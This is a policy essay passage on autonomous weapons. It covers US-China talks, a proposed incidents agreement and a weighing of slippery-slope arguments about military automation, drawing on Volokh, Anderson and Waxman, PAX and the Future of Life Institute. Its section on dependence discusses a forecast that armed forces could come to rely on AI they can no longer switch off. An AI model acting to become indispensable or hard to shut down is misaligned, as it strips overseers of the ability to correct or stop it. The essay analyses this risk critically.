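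Voice of America also reported in November that the military agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. China's account said more generally that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December in "The AI arms race has a new front". A finance minister announced the agreement, and three weeks earlier the United States had voted at the UN against negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons. A Pentagon official could not use the agreement to reject a particular weapon, though it may still matter.

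A spoken promise can change what each side expects of the other, but not what a state gains by cheating. It can help if T is low enough for trust to matter, but does nothing if T is 4. Such a promise might do some good for large operations, where both governments would want a person to decide anyway, and much less for battles between drones.

Horowitz proposes a more practical measure, an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would give countries a forum to share information about the autonomous systems they deploy, so that an accident would be less likely to lead to escalation. Neither side would have to open its software to inspectors, because the agreement would deal with encounters that both had witnessed. The channel announced in September could carry incident reports if the two governments agreed on what to report and how quickly.

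## Which slippery-slope arguments does the evidence support?

The fear that a rival will force a country to automate is one of several slippery-slope arguments about weapons. In each, a step that seems acceptable now helps bring about a later one that does not. Many people call this reasoning a fallacy, because accepting a gun that shoots down missiles does not logically commit anyone to accepting a drone that hunts people.

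In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) defines a slippery slope as any situation in which decision A, which a person may like, materially raises the chance that others will later take decision B, which that person opposes. Because others take the later decision, a minister who sees a clear difference between shooting at missiles and shooting at people may still worry that her successors will not see it.

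A first step can be worth taking even if it makes a worse one more likely. Suppose a minister values decision A at 10 and decision B at minus 100. If A raises the chance of B from 30 to 35 per cent, the added expected loss is 5, so A is still worth having. If A raises it to 50 per cent, the added expected loss is 20 and she should oppose A. By the same reasoning, a navy whose ships might sink without automatic guns would have reason to give them up only if it expected them to make a harmful later decision much more likely.

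### How one decision helps to bring about another

A later decision becomes easier when an earlier one has already paid for most of it. In Volokh's example, 20 per cent of voters want no street cameras, 20 per cent want cameras that delete their recordings quickly, and 60 per cent want cameras with face recognition and permanent storage. But 30 per cent of the people who like cameras in principle think they cost too much, so a proposal for the full system would get only 42 per cent. The modest system gets 56 per cent, because supporters of the full system vote for it too. Once the cameras are up, cost is no longer an objection, and 60 per cent vote to add face recognition. The people who wanted only the modest system have helped to bring about the one they most oppose, although nobody has changed their mind about surveillance.

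The nearest equivalent among weapons is a drone that steers itself into a target its operator has marked, since a software update may be enough to let it choose its own targets. A ministry that would have refused to buy a self-targeting drone could therefore already own most of the technology for one.

A decision to allow a practice can also change attitudes toward it, because people who lack the time or knowledge to judge the practice may reasonably treat its legality as evidence that it is acceptable. Volokh expects this to happen more when the subject is technical, people trust the institution in charge, and few have strong feelings about the issue. He offers these conditions as plausible conjectures and has not tested them.

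Small changes may also escape attention. Voters and legislators have limited time, and people who fight every minor change risk looking like extremists. A series of steps can therefore pass even if the same voters and legislators would have rejected them as a single proposal.

Volokh wrote about voters, legislators and judges, and suggested only in passing that his analysis may apply to executive decisions. Ministries and commanders make most decisions about autonomy, often in secret. This probably helps small changes pass unnoticed, but it also makes the slope harder for outsiders to document.

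He also explains that slopes are unlikely when people are well informed, keep their views and always prefer options closer to their own position. Supporters of a modest system can then vote with enthusiasts to adopt it and later with sceptics to block its expansion.

### When one step merely follows another

Although the Harpy followed Phalanx by about a decade, it developed from homing missiles, so the technical history does not support a slippery slope from one to the other.

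Two steps may occur together because something else causes both. In a hypothetical group of 100 states, half face a serious military threat. Of the 50 threatened states, 80 per cent buy automatic defences and 60 per cent buy autonomous attack drones. Of the other 50, 20 per cent buy the defences and 10 per cent buy the drones. Within each half, buying one has no effect on buying the other.

| | States | Of these, states that buy attack drones | Share |
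|---|---|---|---|
| Bought automatic defences | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Did not | 50 | 10 | 20% |

States with automatic defences are two and a half times as likely as other states to have attack drones, but the defences did not lead to the drones. The totals alone would wrongly suggest that acquiring automatic defences makes a state much more likely to acquire attack drones.

Volokh has the same difficulty with gun laws. Confiscation eventually followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, but he accepts that nobody can be sure registration helped cause it. The best evidence of causation is a traceable link between the steps, as with Patriot, whose automatic firing logic came from an earlier nuclear missile defence system. Cases where further steps seemed likely but didn't follow are also useful, and Volokh asks researchers to study them. One is the British Brimstone missile,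 whose users put a person back in charge.

### Five arguments and who makes them

People who make slippery-slope arguments about weapons disagree about what to do. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, oppose a ban. Their 2013 paper, *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argued that autonomy would arrive in steps too small for a treaty to catch. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, also sees the change as gradual but wants new law to stop it. Its report on the arms industry, *Slippery Slope* (Slijper 2019), describes a shrinking human role, with loitering munitions the most likely to cross the line.

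The *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) warned of an arms race and asked for a ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control. An early count by its host, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, listed 2,981 AI and robotics researchers among about 20,000 signatories. More recently, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, described in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) how societies and armed forces could come to depend on AI that they can no longer switch off.

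The article *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* lists four types of slippery-slope argument distinguished by the philosopher Douglas Walton. A sorites argument, named after the puzzle of how many grains make a heap, depends on a vague boundary. A precedent argument depends on treating like cases alike. A causal argument depends on one event bringing about another, and a full argument combines the other three. Each type has a counterpart in the debate about weapons.

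| Argument | Type | Who makes it | What should happen if it is right | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No line separates automatic from autonomous weapons | Sorites | Anderson and Waxman | Governments cannot agree on what to forbid | Partly supported |
| Accepting one use spreads acceptance to others | Precedent | Bode and Watts; in part Slijper | Officials justify new kinds of weapon by old ones | Not supported, except between similar uses |
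| Each step creates dependence | Causal | Hendrycks and colleagues | Attempts to go back fail or cost too much | Partly supported |
| Competition forces the next step | Causal | Signatories of the open letter | Rivals copy each other and restraint by one side collapses | Untested for machines that choose targets |
| Fully autonomous weapons are inevitable | Full | Anderson and Waxman, with reservations | No reversal lasts | Not supported |

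### Can anyone draw a line?

Anderson and Waxman illustrate the vague boundary with a small armed robot that scouts for soldiers in a town. At first it points out threats and a person decides whether to fire. In a later version, the robot attacks unless a person stops it from firing. In a still later version, it fires by itself and asks permission only when it expects civilian harm above a set level. They conclude that the human role will recede so gradually that agreement on which weapons to prohibit will be "unattainable".

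Their example has a fairly clear line. Under the American directive, the robot becomes autonomous when the person no longer has to approve an attack and can only veto it. It would also need senior review at that point, because it attacks people.

Anderson and Waxman's argument is stronger when they consider what the operator contributes rather than the operator's formal role. They point out that a system can be autonomous in effect if its operators lack the time or training to do their part. Patriot's crews in 2003 were an example, but no definition based on who presses the button would have classified the system as autonomous. The drone swarm that has to hunt for scattered tanks is another hard case.

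The Geneva diplomats' September 2026 report kept a definition, and the remaining dispute was over whether the rules should be binding. This suggests that vagueness was not the main obstacle.

A rule can restrict weapons without measuring their autonomy. The Mine Ban Treaty defines the mines it bans by what sets them off. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's law blog, argues for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. This ban would depend on what the weapon attacks, however much of the work the machine does. It would have borderline cases, such as a lorry full of soldiers, but they are not the ones Anderson and Waxman worry about. Anderson and Waxman propose something similar themselves, suggesting that responsible states could forbid early autonomous weapons to fire if they detect anyone within a set distance of the target.

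### Does acceptance spread?

Bode and Watts argue that decades of automatic air defence have made a small human role seem normal. Acceptance does appear to spread within a single weapon or between very similar ones. Patriot's automatic mode went from forbidden to routine, and Phalanx moved from ships to bases on land.

The more worrying prediction is that acceptance will spread from defending against missiles to attacking people. Yet far more states operate air defences than autonomous attack drones, and most loitering munitions still have a person in the loop. No official in the record justifies an autonomous attack drone by citing the automated guns that defend ships.

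Volokh's conditions may explain why acceptance stopped where it did. Missile defence is technical, the public leaves it to experts, and few people feel strongly about a machine that destroys another machine. Machines that kill people meet more opposition, and Slijper cites a poll in 26 countries in which 61 per cent of respondents opposed lethal autonomous weapons. He also found that arms companies, which had long used "autonomous" as a selling point, had begun to stress human control, as STM later did with its Kargu-2. They would have had little reason to do so if decades of automatic guns had made autonomous weapons acceptable. By the same reasoning, acceptance is most likely to grow where the target is a machine, as with defences against drones.

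Slijper's own evidence does not show a slide either. PAX asked 50 arms companies about their policies and ranked 30 as high concern because they worked on relevant technology and gave no meaningful answer. Only one American company replied, so the ranking partly measures companies' willingness to talk to a peace organisation. Slijper explicitly draws no conclusions about how autonomous particular products are. The survey shows that many companies could build autonomous weapons and have not promised not to, which is a reason for concern but is little evidence of whether earlier weapons caused later ones.

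### What forty years of supervision show

Slijper concedes that some of the weapons he covers had been in use for years "without causing major legal or ethical issues", but he says growing autonomy now puts human control over them at risk. Ships' defences have the longest record, and their crews can still override them.

If navies had a fixed 10 per cent chance each year of dropping the supervisor from Phalanx, the probability of supervision lasting the 46 years from 1980 to 2026 would be 0.9⁴⁶, or less than 1 per cent. With a 5 per cent chance each year, the probability would be about 9 per cent, and with a 2 per cent chance, about 39 per cent. The record is therefore strong evidence against a steep slope but weak evidence against a gentle one. The calculation assumes that conditions stay the same.

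Supervising a weapon on a ship takes little extra effort because the crew is already aboard, whereas supervising a drone requires a radio link and an operator who could be flying something else. The half-automated arrangement on ships has therefore been stable under conditions that gave little reason to automate further. The pressure to remove the supervisor is stronger for drones in Ukraine, but the record there covers only a few years.

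A weapon that officially has a human supervisor can end up unsupervised during a missile attack, as reportedly happened with Patriot in the Gulf. But Aegis captains mostly keep the most automatic setting off, which would be surprising if using a function always led people to use it more.

### Does each step create dependence?

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an unintended loss of control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. People then lose the skills they would need to take over again, and switching the machines off becomes more and more damaging. They compare the result to a power grid, which a country cannot shut down without enormous harm, and think the armed forces could not remove AI without endangering the nation.

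The passage is a forecast, mostly about the economy, and includes no military cases. The Patriot missile system is one that fits well, since the Army could not quickly restore human judgement once its crews had lost the skill. The cost of replacing drone operators also supports the forecast.

"Irreversible", a word Hendrycks and colleagues use in a heading, is too strong for autonomy in weapons. The Air Force withdrew Patriot batteries' authority to fire within days, Ukrainian crews took some decisions back from machines during a war, and the US Navy retired a missile that searched for its own targets. These cases don't refute the argument, because dependence was weak in some and the change was partial in others. But they show that the difficulty of going back varies a great deal and depends mostly on whether trained people are still available.

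The comparison with a power grid fails for a similar reason. People use electricity all day, but most weapons sit idle most of the time, so a force at peace can retrain its crews without losing anything it immediately needs. A better comparison may be Volokh's example of a new government programme, which creates staff and beneficiaries who press for it to grow. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command and the Army's robotics careers could produce such a group, but it is too early to know whether its members would resist a reduction.

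Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend that states adopt AI-enabled weapons, because a force without them would be outmatched. So their argument about dependence rests partly on competition between states. A country with no capable rival could accept the drawbacks of removing its automation slowly.

### Does competition force the next step?

The open letter said that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, an arms race would be "virtually inevitable" and the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". It estimated that the technology was years away, not decades. Its definition of these weapons excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, for which people make the targeting decisions.

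About ten years later, Russia reportedly deployed the V2U, a drone that selects its own targets. If the Ukrainian intelligence report is right, the timing predicted by the letter's signatories looks good. They were also right that small armed drones would become cheap and that armies would buy them in huge numbers. But they expected the drones to become cheap and able to choose their own targets at the same time, and so far people fly nearly all of them. In the early figures from Ukraine, only a small minority could even steer themselves over the last stretch.

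Older cases fit less well. Israel went ahead with the Harpy and several other states bought it, but the American, British and German governments cancelled their own programmes despite any pressure they felt to field the weapons.

Anderson and Waxman predicted one form of pressure more precisely. In 2013 they wrote that an enemy might jam the link between a weapon and its operator, and that one remedy would be to cut the link and let the machine follow its own programming. Terminal guidance in Ukraine is a limited version of this remedy, though it is a response to jamming rather than to a rival's autonomous weapons.

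The argument depends most on the step from machines that steer weapons to machines that choose targets. Testing it would require a war in which both sides can use machines to select targets on a large scale and one side tries to hold back. No war has yet met these conditions, so the argument remains plausible but untested.

### Is the end of the slope inevitable?

In *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, a 2012 draft, Anderson and Waxman wrote that lethal autonomous machines "will inevitably enter the future battlefield" one small step at a time. In a more careful 2013 essay, they call the advance of automation inevitable but expect genuine autonomy to stay rare for the foreseeable future, driven by special needs such as speed. They also deny that their prediction is a disguised threat.

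If the claim is that some weapons will choose their own targets, it is too weak, because this was already true when they wrote, as they acknowledge by mentioning Phalanx and Patriot. If it is that armed forces will generally hand over the choice of target, it is too strong, because nothing in the mechanisms supports it. According to *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, a slope makes the next step more likely, but not necessarily highly likely, let alone inevitable. Even if each of five steps has an 80 per cent chance of following the one before, the chance of reaching the end is only 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent.

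The retired anti-ship Tomahawk, the cancelled munitions and the mine ban all count against the claim that a slide toward greater autonomy is inevitable. Anderson and Waxman call the mine ban "very much the exception rather than the rule" and note that earlier prohibitions on submarines and military aircraft eroded. But they also cite the ban on poison gas, which has largely held for a century. The mine ban has lasted too, though it has lost five members.

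Anderson and Waxman's practical lesson does not depend on full autonomy being inevitable. If change is gradual, a treaty aimed at the final stage may come too late or miss its target. In a reply to Human Rights Watch, they proposed that states build legal and ethical standards into each stage of design instead of trying to pre-empt the end of a "slow technological creep". They also feared that a ban would rule out weapons that might one day spare civilians, a benefit they weigh more heavily than the campaigners do.

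The American directive is close to what Anderson and Waxman wanted, since it requires a new review once small changes to an approved weapon add up. The weak point is that states police themselves, and American officials have declined to say which weapons they have reviewed. Anderson and Waxman had urged Washington to resist its habit of secrecy, partly because other countries cannot adopt standards they know little about.

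National standards and a treaty can be compatible. Volokh observes that people may reject a useful first step because they fear the next one, and that a firm barrier against the next step can win their support for the first. His example is a constitutional right to own guns, which would let gun owners accept registration without fearing confiscation. A ban on machines that target people could work the same way. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots judged Phalanx acceptable and asked for a treaty in the same guide, so at least one group of critics was prepared to accept some autonomous weapons in exchange for a treaty.

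### Would rules on weapons set a pattern for AI?

Some supporters of a treaty reverse the slippery-slope argument and say that a good first step makes later ones easier. They argue that governing very powerful AI would require rival states to restrain themselves despite secrecy, military interest and the fear of falling behind. Rules on autonomous weapons face the same obstacles, but the case is easier because the weapons are unpopular and many AI researchers want limits. General AI institutions mostly leave out military matters, so they would not get practice in overcoming these obstacles. If governments succeeded with weapons, they would have methods, officials and some trust to draw on later.

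Three of Volokh's mechanisms could produce such an effect. Inspectors and reporting systems set up for weapons would make later rules cheaper to enforce. A treaty would make limits on AI seem normal. And a victory would make its campaigners look stronger, which brings in allies and money.

Since there is no treaty yet, nobody can observe any of this, and the claim is untested. Some things would count as evidence for it if they happened:

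- Negotiators of a wider AI agreement copy wording or inspection methods from a weapons agreement, as the ICRC took "presence, proximity or contact" from the Mine Ban Treaty.
- Officials cite the weapons rules when they defend other limits on AI.
- States that accepted limits on weapons later accept limits on AI more readily than similar states that did not. The comparison has to be between similar states, since a government that likes international rules would probably accept both anyway.

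The claim that rules on weapons shape wider rules on AI would be weaker if the wider rules came first or did not refer to weapons. The European Union regulated AI without waiting for a weapons treaty, and its law excludes systems used only for military purposes. The US-Chinese promise to keep people in control of nuclear weapons may support the claim, because two years later China's account of the Shenzhen talks extended the idea of human control to AI in general. But the same two governments were discussing both, so the later statement may have come more from their relationship than from the earlier promise.

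Failure might also set a pattern. The review conference in November 2026 extended the drafting by two years, and Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called for campaigners to take the issue elsewhere. The failure may not hurt the campaigners' standing much, because people learn little about a movement's strength from a defeat they expected, and Arab News' *‘A moral red line’?* (2026) had reported scepticism about the talks before they opened. Taking the issue elsewhere would follow the example of the mine ban, which the largest military powers never joined. If they stayed out again, other states might still learn from a weapons treaty how to write rules for AI, but the treaty would set no precedent for restraint among the countries most likely to race.
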